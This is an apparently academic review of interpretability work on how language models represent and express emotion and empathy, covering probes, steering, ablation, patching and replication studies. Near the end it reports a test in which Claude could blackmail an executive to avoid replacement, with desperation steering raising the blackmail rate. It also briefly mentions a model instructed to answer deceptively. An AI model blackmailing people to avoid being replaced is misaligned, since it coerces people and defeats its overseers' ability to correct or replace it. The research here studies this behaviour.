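A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A reliable reading is enough for some purposes, such as alerting staff when a user seems desperate. To show that the information affects the model's reply, researchers use steering, ablation or activation patching.

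Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push along *v*. If replies become steadily more sorrowful as α rises, the push is sufficient to change them. Researchers also need to show that a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect, that the text remains coherent, and that unrelated qualities don't change.

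Steering experiments can mislead whether they succeed or fail. Strong steering may produce activations that no real text would, so its effect may not reflect how the model normally works. A failure may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer or strength. A good probe is also weak evidence that steering will work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) looked at failures in medical language models and found almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence about a case and how much steering changed it. It also cites the reverse, where a direction steers a model although probes can't decode it.

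Ablation takes a direction out:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If the behaviour weakens, the model was probably relying on something along *w*. In the example with two numbers, removing (1, 0) moves the formal sad text from (3, 2) to (0, 2), where the formal neutral text also ends up. This removes the sadness, but also half of what formality added. Removing the logistic-regression direction (1, −1) leaves the sad texts at (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5) and the neutral ones at (0, 0) and (2, 2), so a new probe could still detect some of the sadness. Some researchers therefore fit a probe, remove its direction and repeat until no probe succeeds.

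Ablation can remove more than the target concept, so a worse reply may reflect damage to other information the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports that erasing its target concept lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Ablation can also remove too little, or remove only one of several copies of the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, unchanged behaviour does not show that the model did not use the information.

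Activation patching copies a model's activations from one text into its processing of another. Marks and Tegmark used it to find that information about truth collects at the full stop. They ran a model on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and on the true claim that Toronto is. Then they reran the false claim repeatedly, each time replacing the activation at one layer and token with its counterpart from the true claim. If the swap pushed the answer towards "TRUE", the model was using information stored at that layer and token.

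Researchers could use activation patching to copy an activation from the model's run on a message about a dog's death into its run on one about a dog's bath. If the model then offers condolences over the bath, the patched location affects its response. However, a whole activation also carries the topic of death and the tone of the message, and either could cause the condolences. Researchers can narrow the test by copying only the part along the probe's direction. Patching can still miss a real effect when other tokens supply the original information.

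All three methods depend on scoring what the model writes, and an insensitive scorer can miss a real change. Jisun first checked whether each scorer could distinguish replies to emotional messages from replies to factual questions. A finer test used 16 pairs of equally warm replies that differed in how specifically they showed understanding. If a scorer can't distinguish the replies in these pairs, unchanged scores after steering are uninformative. Steering also can't raise the score of a reply that already has the maximum, whereas ablation can still lower it.

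### Finding features without labels

A probe can only find what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns without labels, by learning to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions, or features, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *Dz*

Each column of *D* is one feature, and *z* lists how active each feature is, with most entries at zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction of *h* and the second penalises using many features at once. *D* typically has several times more columns than *h* has entries. Researchers then name a feature, for example "grief", based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

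The name given to an autoencoder feature is a guess, and the feature may not be a stable part of the model. According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders that start from different random settings often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature can also fail to activate when a narrower one activates instead. They describe a feature for words beginning with "S" that doesn't activate on "short", because "short" has its own feature. Similarly, a grief feature could fail to activate on text about funerals if funerals have their own feature. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

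Sparse autoencoders can also show which features make up a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a nine-billion-parameter model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little influence on the answer. Even the influential features did not control honesty as such. In one test, removing them switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and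 the model became no more accurate.

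## Probing evidence that models represent people's emotions

Much recent research on emotion in language models builds on the probes that Sofroniew and colleagues made for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion, and was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the 205,200 stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting from the 50th token because a story may take a few sentences to show what the character feels.

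The vector for "sad" is the average activation for the sad stories minus the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes what emotional text has in common, so the vector captures how sadness differs from other emotions. The researchers also ran neutral conversations through the model, found the directions in which the activations varied most, and removed those directions from every emotion vector, since that variation has little to do with emotion.

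In ordinary documents and chat logs, each vector was most active on passages that matched its emotion. The vectors also made related words more likely as the next token. For example, the "sad" vector made "grief" and "tears" more likely, and the "desperate" vector did the same for "urgent" and "bankrupt".

### Meaning or vocabulary?

Success at identifying emotions in stories is weak evidence by itself, because static word vectors also do well at it. *World Properties without World Models* used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a different model had written to the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion. The paper suggests looking for evidence about the model itself in steering and in tests that barely change the wording, such as the one that varied a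 dose of Tylenol.

In one version of the Tylenol test, a user says they feel great now that the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active. Its activity did not clearly differ between the two messages in early layers, but the difference grew in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

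They found a similar progression with negation. In early layers, the emotion word activated its vector whether the user claimed to feel the emotion or *not* to feel it. By the late layers, the activation had dropped to nearly zero for the negated version. As with the dose, averaged word vectors would be almost the same for both versions. These tests used few templates, but they are better evidence of emotional understanding than thousands of correctly sorted stories.

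### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" reading in the Tylenol example as the model's assessment of the danger. The user isn't terrified, and the reading is closer to how a nurse would see the situation. Such a reading could be very useful in a chatbot, but it would be wrong to report it as the user's emotion.

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. Across these messages, the emotion readings at the end of the user's text were almost uncorrelated (0.11) with the readings at the colon just before the reply. Readings in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's text. The "loving"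 vector rose at the colon in all eight cases.

The "sad" reading for the owner of the dead dog was also taken at that colon, so it probably reflects the model's upcoming condolences more than the owner's grief.

Claude can keep track of who feels what. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred to one of them, for example as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

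The vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current text and don't form a lasting mood, but they carry some context forward. If a user says their marriage has been hard lately and then describes a big anniversary party, the "happy" reading stays lower throughout the description than if they had said it was going well.

To look for a more lasting internal state, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions but did not always show it. The probe identified the emotion 76% of the time when the character was hiding it and 39% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. These results may not reflect a lasting state, because the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of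 the training dialogues. They add that a lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or that the model might reconstruct the emotion when needed by attending to earlier tokens.

### How closely the layout matches human ratings

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to identify the axes that resemble valence and arousal. The first component accounts for about a quarter of the variation among the 171 vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones.

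They then compared these components with ratings from a study in which people judged emotion words for pleasantness and arousal. Across the 45 words on both lists, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in common, about two thirds for pleasantness and slightly under half for arousal.

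Two groups have tried to reproduce this in models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-27B, a base model from Google, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. Each model wrote its own set of stories, and the researchers ran both sets through both models.

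| Model under study | Who wrote the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

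The figures for the two small models come from whichever layer gave the best result and use a different set of human ratings, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. With only 45 words, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could also be due to chance.

The match on valence holds up well. The match on arousal depends heavily on the stories, since both small models did much better with those that Gemma wrote. Hollowell also found that arousal no longer matched the second component when the analysis used only the 45 words that people had rated, instead of all 171. He therefore doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, even though his figure of 0.67 is almost identical to the original.

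Hollowell also measured how much of the layout is present before the first layer, when each token is still represented by a fixed vector. The correlation with valence was already 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Much of the information about how pleasant an emotion is therefore comes from the fixed vectors, while arousal depends more on what the layers compute. Sofroniew and colleagues had described the layout as a sanity check and suggested that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show it too.

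All these stories came from language models, which may write about emotions in unusually tidy ways. Choi and Weber used Reddit comments that people had written and other people had labelled. They mapped the emotions by how easily a probe could tell each pair apart, and compared the maps with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. However, they fitted the probes only to comments whose emotion the model had named correctly when prompted. These made up just 19% of comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the maps describe the clearest cases.

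Gemma-2-27B has had no assistant training, so its emotion vectors must have come from learning to predict text, as the predictive argument implies.

### Stories without emotion words

Keeman tested whether models can recognise an emotion from events alone. One vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a photo and a small urn at the other place. Most readers would recognise grief, although the text names no feeling. Keeman wrote 96 vignettes like this, covering eight emotions, and 96 neutral texts on the same topics. He ran them through six models, three base and three instruction-tuned, with one to nine billion parameters.

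Probes that only had to separate emotional from neutral texts had an AUROC of 1.000 in five models and 0.999 in the sixth. They reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Keeman wrote 24 neutral passages to be as vivid as the vignettes. The probe in the smallest model classified none of them as emotional and gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional.

These passages are about tidal flats, watchmaking and calibrating a spectrometer, and Keeman deliberately left out danger, urgency and relationships between people. The probe may therefore be detecting that somebody has something at stake. That isn't trivial to detect, and it may be most of what makes a text emotional, but detecting it is less than recognising a feeling.

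Vocabulary explains part of the result. When the probe used only the fixed token vectors, before any layer had processed the text, it gave the vivid neutral passages an average probability of 0.32. The average fell to 0.04 by the tenth layer, which suggests that the layers correct some mistakes caused by word associations.

Identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed was harder. The probes' AUROC was between 0.999 and 1.000 for texts containing emotion words and between 0.933 and 0.989 for the vignettes, with smaller drops in larger models. Keeman concludes that identifying an emotion depends partly on keywords. But the keyword texts came from a different source, a collection of accounts by members of the public, so some of the drop may come from the vignettes being subtler in other ways. A fairer test would insert emotion words into the vignettes and leave the rest unchanged.

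Keeman proposes that models have separable mechanisms for detecting and categorising emotional content, but the probe scores alone don't establish this. Distinguishing grief from a neutral event such as a shopping trip is easier than distinguishing grief from terror, so a single representation could give a perfect score on the first task and a slightly lower one on the second.

Keeman's main causal evidence comes from activation patching. The model had to name the emotion in a vignette, and Keeman replaced the model's activation just before the answer with one from a text that contained emotion words. The patch succeeded in up to 7 of 8 pairs when the two texts conveyed the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when they conveyed different emotions, such as rage patched into grief. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model name the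 vignette's own emotion.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as a successful patch, and the paper is inconsistent about that. In its description of the method, a patch succeeds if the model's answer moves towards the emotion of the *source* text. But a rage patch that made the model answer "rage" about a grief vignette would have carried the specific emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. His interpretation only makes sense if success means naming the vignette's emotion correctly. Until the definition is clear, the patching result can't support the claim of two mechanisms.

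Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes, and no independent panel checked that readers recognise the intended emotions. He also tested whether vignettes about the same emotion in different settings had more similar activations than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only four vignettes per setting, the study had a low chance of detecting a real effect, so this result is weak evidence either way.

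### What happens to the user's emotion in the reply

Bollepally and colleagues traced emotion from the user's message to the model's answer in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took 400 descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions from a public collection of conversations and trained a probe on every layer of the model. The best probe, at layer 11, classified 63.6% of new descriptions correctly. A classifier using weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the initial token vectors reached 54.5%, so the model's layers added about nine percentage points over the words alone.

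The accuracy is modest partly because some of the chosen emotions are similar. In separate tests on pairs, a probe could tell "lonely" from "furious" 98.8% of the time but "afraid" from "terrified" only 60.3%, slightly worse than a baseline using word counts. People might not agree on which of those two labels fits a frightening situation, such as meeting a mountain lion.

The researchers then gave the model 200 opening messages and recorded its attention as it wrote each reply. Emotion-related tokens in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens. This fits the idea that the model uses the emotional parts of the message. However, a token counted as emotion-related if its layer-11 activation pointed at least slightly in the direction of the labelled emotion. Words like "the" and "on" would rarely qualify, so some of the difference may be between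 words with content and words without it. The researchers could check this by comparing emotional words with equally informative words about, say, food. They also acknowledge that attention to a token doesn't establish that it influenced the reply.

Finally, they measured how closely the message and the reply each aligned with the direction for the user's emotion, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The average fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), and by about 0.08 for "lonely" and "sad". It barely changed for "hopeful" and rose by 0.070 for "grateful".

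A drop could mean that the model lost track of the user's feelings, or that it responded as a good listener would. The second explanation fits the pattern across emotions fairly well, since listeners have more reason to share gratitude or sadness than rage. The results from Claude are similar, in that its readings before a reply can differ greatly from those in the user's message.

But a general tendency to write positive text would produce much the same pattern. Bollepally and colleagues instructed the model to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which would encourage a calm tone whatever the user felt. The replies also scored worst on emotions that a listener might be expected to share to some degree. When the user's emotion was "devastated", it was never the closest match to the reply among the ten emotions.

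Some of the opening messages make the measure hard to interpret. In one labelled "furious", the user says only that they spent five hours baking a cake, and in one labelled "grateful", the user says that their car broke down on the way to work. The labels describe the whole conversation, but the model saw only its first line. Even in the users' own messages, the labelled emotion was the closest of the ten only 50.5% of the time. A kind reply to the driver might well look more "grateful" than the driver's message, even if the model detected no gratitude.

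The measure also can't distinguish a reply that acknowledges anger from one that expresses it. "You must be furious" might align with the "furious" direction because it names the emotion, while a patient offer to help might not align at all. Comparing the model's replies with those of human listeners would help, but Bollepally and colleagues leave that to future work. If people's replies to angry messages show the same drop, it would be hard to call the drop a failure.

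### Whether the representation holds across datasets

Some earlier studies found that emotion appears in a model's early layers, while others found it in the middle layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that the results differed because the studies had used different texts and instructions, so they ran the same probes on several datasets, including tweets, dialogues, accounts of personal events and texts written by a language model.

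The probe's accuracy depended heavily on both the texts and the instructions. With no instruction, a probe on the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model correctly identified which of six emotions a text expressed for 95% of the model-written texts but only 54% of the tweets. Accuracy on the tweets rose to 79% when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, but only to 56% with a longer prompt that asked for the same thing.

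When the prompt asks for an emotion, a probe on the last token may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give. People who want comfort don't usually ask a chatbot to classify their feelings, so the lower figure may be more relevant to empathy. The gap between model-written texts and tweets is also a reason for caution about studies that rely on generated stories.

Maheswaran and Desarkar nevertheless found that the emotion directions were much the same across datasets. They extracted a direction for each emotion from one dataset, then tested on another whether it scored a text expressing that emotion higher than a text expressing a different one. Using a direction from a different dataset reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that a model represents sadness similarly in a tweet and in a dialogue, although choosing between two texts is an easy task.

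The directions are less consistent across layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the first component stopped tracking valence around layer 18 on one set of stories, though the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed. A probe or steering vector from one layer may therefore fail at another.

A model that has a shared representation can't necessarily reason with it. Maheswaran and Desarkar also gave models complex scenarios, some involving several emotions or points of view, and asked what a particular person would feel. Telling the models to think step by step mostly left their answers unchanged. The answers that did change were usually ones the models had been uncertain about.

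A person's emotion depends on how they interpret what has happened to them. Psychologists call these interpretations appraisals, and they include whether an event matters to the person, whether they can control it and who caused it. Someone who loses a job may feel anger if the manager was unfair and guilt if they were careless themselves. Tak and colleagues looked for appraisals inside language models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). Shou and Guan report in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) that Tak and colleagues could both probe and steer general appraisal concepts. Keeman adds that the team found emotion information mainly in the middle layers and could transfer it between texts by patching.

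Shou and Guan applied the idea to the jealousy people feel when somebody outdoes them. According to psychological theory, this jealousy requires a rival who has done better, and it is stronger when the contest matters to the person's sense of who they are. For each of these two factors, they used 200 pairs of vignettes, and the vignettes in each pair differed only in that factor. They also built a direction for whether the events happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which shouldn't affect jealousy.

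In eight models, the internal representation of jealousy was roughly a weighted sum of two factors, whether a rival had won and how much the contest mattered. Steering along these factors changed how jealous the model judged the character to be. This goes further than recognising sad or angry text, because the model's judgement depends on the reasons for the feeling. A weighted sum only approximately matches the theory, in which the contest's importance amplifies jealousy that the rival has already provoked. In a weighted sum, importance adds the same amount of jealousy whether or not a rival has won.

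### Does representing emotions amount to having them?

The studies described so far concern cognitive empathy. To test whether emotion vectors also affect what a model prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

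They then added emotion vectors to the tokens describing half of the activities, which produced the 212-point rise for "blissful" and the 303-point fall for "hostile". On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead means the model would choose the steered activity 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the original preferences.

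The vectors clearly affect the model's choices, but they may not act as a mood. The researchers made each vector half as long as a typical activation and applied it only to the words describing the activity. This may be much like rewriting "format data into tables" as a blissful way to spend an afternoon. The model would then choose the activity because it looks pleasant, without anything that resembles feeling blissful.

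The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that findings like these fall short of "functional emotions". They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, but they do think the system has to interpret situations flexibly and then reorganise how it works as a whole. When a person is frightened, for example, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, the urge to escape takes over, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see Claude's vectors as learned representations of emotion concepts, which influence the next word as any other piece of context would.

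Part of their case is that brain scans of the same human emotion differ across people and situations, so a consistent "fear" vector seems to them more like the meaning of a word than a state of fear. But the vector is consistent partly because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged 1,200 stories for each emotion, which would produce a single stable vector however much the individual stories varied. To test the objection, researchers would need to compare the activations for individual episodes of fear.

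The argument about reorganisation is more serious. Claude performs the same sequence of computations for every token, whatever the emotion, so it can't decide faster in the way a frightened person does. But it could write less reasoning before it acts, which would be a reasonable equivalent and is easy to measure. Goldenberg and Gross also write that the model's attention doesn't narrow. The network's structure is fixed, but where it attends depends on its activations, so adding a "terrified" vector could shift attention towards a threat. The Claude study measured only what the model wrote and preferred, so it doesn't show whether this shift occurs.

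They may be too dismissive about motivation. They describe anger and fear as changing the probability and character of a person's actions. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, steering it towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. This is a large change in the probability of an action, in the direction we would expect from a desperate person.

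The disagreement is partly about the word "functional". Sofroniew and colleagues use it for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and that depends on an internal representation of that emotion. They state that the mechanism may differ greatly from the human one, and that they found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. Their evidence supports this narrower claim. Goldenberg and Gross want the term to mean that the state plays the same role in the model as in a person, and there is much less evidence for that.

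The dispute matters mainly for affective empathy, which requires the model to be in an emotional state of its own. For cognitive empathy, a learned representation of what grief is and when it occurs is enough to recognise a grieving user. The blackmail experiment can't settle whether the model is in such a state, because the researchers kept adding the vector throughout the test and so caused the persistence themselves. A better test would present a threat once, early in a long task, and measure whether the model keeps returning to it, reasons more briefly and takes fewer risks until the threat is resolved.

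## Directions for expressed empathy and what happens when they are altered

A model can represent a user's grief accurately and still write a cold reply, so emotion vectors alone don't explain why chat assistants seem empathic. Some researchers have looked for directions that distinguish more empathic replies from less empathic ones, then added or removed those directions to see whether the model's replies changed.

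### How researchers score a reply

Most of this research measures expressed empathy with EPITOME. Sharma, Miner and colleagues designed it for volunteers who answer posts on mental health forums (*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, 2020). It gives each reply three scores, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The examples below are possible replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

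| Score | What it rewards | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Showing an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asking about what the person left unsaid | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

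A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three.

Sharma and colleagues define an emotional reaction as a feeling the supporter has after reading the post, but a language model can score 2 just by writing that it feels sad. The person who wrote the post doesn't score the replies and might find a high-scoring one unhelpful.

Eight trained raters labelled 10,143 replies. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers use these labels to train classifiers, which can then score thousands of model replies. However, of the 3,081 replies from Reddit, 1,321 had a strong interpretation and only 115 had a weak one, which is the middle score, so a classifier has few examples of it to learn from.

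### Leaving a task to help someone

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied something closer to empathic concern, the willingness to leave an assigned task to help someone even if the task suffers. In one scenario, the model is supposed to be collecting coins when it encounters someone being harassed.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five such scenarios. They were told to prioritise compassion in one text of each pair and, in the other, to prioritise efficiency and treat everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. Cadile then fitted difference-of-means probes to the activations of three smaller models as they processed 35 of the pairs, and tested them on the other 15. At the best layer, AUROC was 1.000 in Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.996 in Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama without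 safety training.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the two kinds of text differ in many ways besides empathy. One kind is warm and the other resembles a planning memo. Cadile also tried 100 random directions in Phi-3. Their average AUROC was 0.50, as expected, but one in twenty scored above about 0.86. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.24, whereas about 0.11 would be typical if the two sets of 15 texts did not differ systematically. Since random directions often separated the texts well, we can't tell from a perfect score which difference the probe detected. Removing 41 empathy-related words left the AUROC at 1.000, so those words don't explain the score, but the other texts presumably still contained the language of efficiency.

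A harder test used 12 responses that Phi-3 had generated and people had scored for empathy. Scores from Phi-3's probe had a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, though with so few responses the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The probes for Qwen and Dolphin had been almost perfect on the original texts, but their scores for these responses barely correlated with the human scores (−0.06 and 0.18), and they classified only five and seven of the 12 correctly.

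The disagreement may have arisen because the probes relied on features of the original texts, such as their style, that the new responses lacked. This is likelier than Cadile's explanation, that models store empathy along different coordinates. Different coordinates would matter if a direction from one model were applied to another, but Qwen's activations contain 3,584 numbers and Phi-3's contain 3,072, so Qwen's probe can only have run on Qwen's own activations. With only 12 responses, the disagreement could also be due to chance.

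All of Phi-3's probe scores were negative, and the more empathic responses scored closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure a lack of task focus more than empathy. The negative sign is not evidence for this, because the zero point of a dot product is arbitrary. The suggestion is still plausible, because every pair of texts contrasted compassion with efficiency, so the probe could not distinguish more compassion from less efficiency.

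Steering gave uneven results. When Cadile steered Qwen away from empathy in the coin scenario, the model wrote that its priority was completing the task, and when he steered it towards empathy, it wrote that it couldn't ignore someone in distress. He reports success rates of 65.3% for Qwen and 61.7% for Phi-3, but doesn't define success. If success means a change in the intended direction, chance alone would give about 50%.

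In Dolphin, 94.4% of the pushes towards empathy succeeded, but pushes away from it produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" repeated. Cadile tentatively suggests that safety training makes models more robust to steering. The size of the push may be a simpler explanation. A push of 10 units was smaller than the average gap between compassionate and efficient texts in Qwen's layer 16 (12.3 units), but ten times the gap in Dolphin's layer 12 (1.0 units).

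### Making replies warmer

Two studies from 2026 used EPITOME to test whether steering can make replies more empathic. Both steered models with difference-of-means directions built from high-scoring and low-scoring replies people had written on Reddit. Jisun did this for emotional reactions and interpretations. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, did it for all three EPITOME scores.

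Jisun first checked whether the directions reflected more than surface style. On new texts, the high-scoring and low-scoring replies were more than 1.3 standard deviations apart in every model before the correction for style, and between 0.67 and 1.10 apart after it. Style therefore accounts for part of the separation, but a moderate difference remains for both scores in all three models.

The table shows how much the emotional reactions score rose, out of a maximum of 2, when Ha and colleagues steered the model towards emotional reactions. The last column shows the result when they instead told the model to respond empathetically, without changing its activations.

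| Model | Jisun, strongest push | Ha and colleagues, push of 1 | Push of 2 | Asking for empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.29 | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.05 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | not tested | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.32 |

Every figure is positive, so the direction affects how much warmth the classifier detects. But the effects are small, and in Llama and Mistral a one-line instruction had a larger effect than steering. Making replies colder was easier. A push of −1 lowered the score by 0.22 to 0.29 in the three models that Ha and colleagues tested.

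Jisun compared the increases with the natural gap between a model's scores for replies to emotional messages and for answers to factual questions. The increases equaled about 26% of this gap in Qwen, 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. They came from the emotional messages, which made up most of the test, while replies to factual questions hardly changed. The direction seems to strengthen warmth where the model would already show some, without adding it where it would be out of place.

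Jisun also tried 12 random directions of the same length, and they hardly changed the score (+0.016 on average in Qwen). This comparison is needed because a strong push in almost any direction will rewrite a reply. Jisun gives the example of two replies to someone whose sibling has stopped speaking to them. In one, the model says it is sorry, and in the other it says it can "sense the pain in your voice". The replies share few words, but an AI judge gave them nearly the same empathy ratings.

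It isn't clear that a person would notice the increase in Qwen. One AI judge agreed with the classifier that the steered replies were warmer, and another did not. Jisun also asked six volunteers, but first tested them on pairs of replies in which one was deliberately warmer. They chose the warmer reply in only 23 of 42 judgements, so their opinions of the steered replies aren't reliable enough to show whether people would notice. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a larger panel could do better. It reports more than 7,000 ratings of emotionally steered text from 190 people, whose judgements of quality correlated with automatic ones at 0.776 on average. But that correlation is for quality, not empathy, and it fell as low as 0.157 in some cases.

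### Measuring whether a reply shows understanding

When Jisun added the direction for interpretations to increase them, no model measurably improved, but the classifier may have been unable to detect an effect. It never gave the middle score to any of 617 test replies, so in practice it rated understanding only as absent or strong. In 16 pairs of equally warm replies that differed in how specifically they showed understanding, it favoured the better reply 11 times, which is within the range of chance. The two AI judges were also unreliable here, because they barely agreed about interpretations (−0.02 to 0.44, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 for warmth). Jisun therefore calls the effect of adding this direction "unmeasurable".

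Ablation gave a clearer result in one model, Gemma. When Jisun removed the interpretations direction from every layer, the classifier's score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. That drop is about as large as the difference in score between Gemma's replies to emotional and factual messages. The replies also became a third shorter, which accounted for most of the drop in an AI judge's ratings. The drop in the classifier's score remained after a correction for length, so Gemma probably relies on something along this direction to express understanding. The tests in Llama and Qwen used only 15 messages each, so they could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

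Ha and colleagues used the same kind of classifier and found large increases in interpretations. A push of 2 raised the score by 1.08 in Llama and 1.36 in Mistral. They acknowledge that their classifier also behaves as though it could only score 0 or 2, which may exaggerate the effect. With only those two scores, an increase of 1.08 means that just over half of the replies moved from 0 to 2.

GPT-5-mini's scores for the same replies rose by only 0.07 in Llama and 0.15 in Mistral. Llama's scores had little room to rise, because its unsteered replies already averaged 1.88 out of 2. The classifier had given those replies 0.46. Because the two scorers disagree this much about unsteered replies, it is hard to know what a change in either score means.

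One published example adds to the doubt. A user wrote about lying on the grass on the way home and recommended time away from electronics. Mistral's steered reply agreed, said that people forget to take breaks in their "fast-paced lives", and thanked the user for sharing. The classifier's interpretations score rose from 0 to 2. The reply is friendly, but it is mostly about life in general and shows no particular insight into what the user felt.

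### Why similar experiments led to different conclusions

Ha and colleagues conclude that expressed empathy is steerable, while Jisun concludes that steering gives at most partial control. For emotional reactions, their measurements are close, and they disagree mainly about what counts as success. Ha and colleagues emphasise that the target score rose in every model, but Jisun emphasises how small the rise was compared with the natural gap. The size of the rise matters more for anyone hoping to make a cold assistant warm.

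The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Ha and colleagues steered at every fourth layer and chose layer 15 because it worked for all three scores in all three models. Jisun chose the layer where the probe best separated the replies after the correction for style. In Llama this was layer 5, where steering had no effect on warmth, and the increase in the table comes from layer 10. A layer that is good for detection can thus be a poor one for steering. A layer chosen by its steering results may have worked by chance, but Ha and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with new samples and got changes in the same directions.

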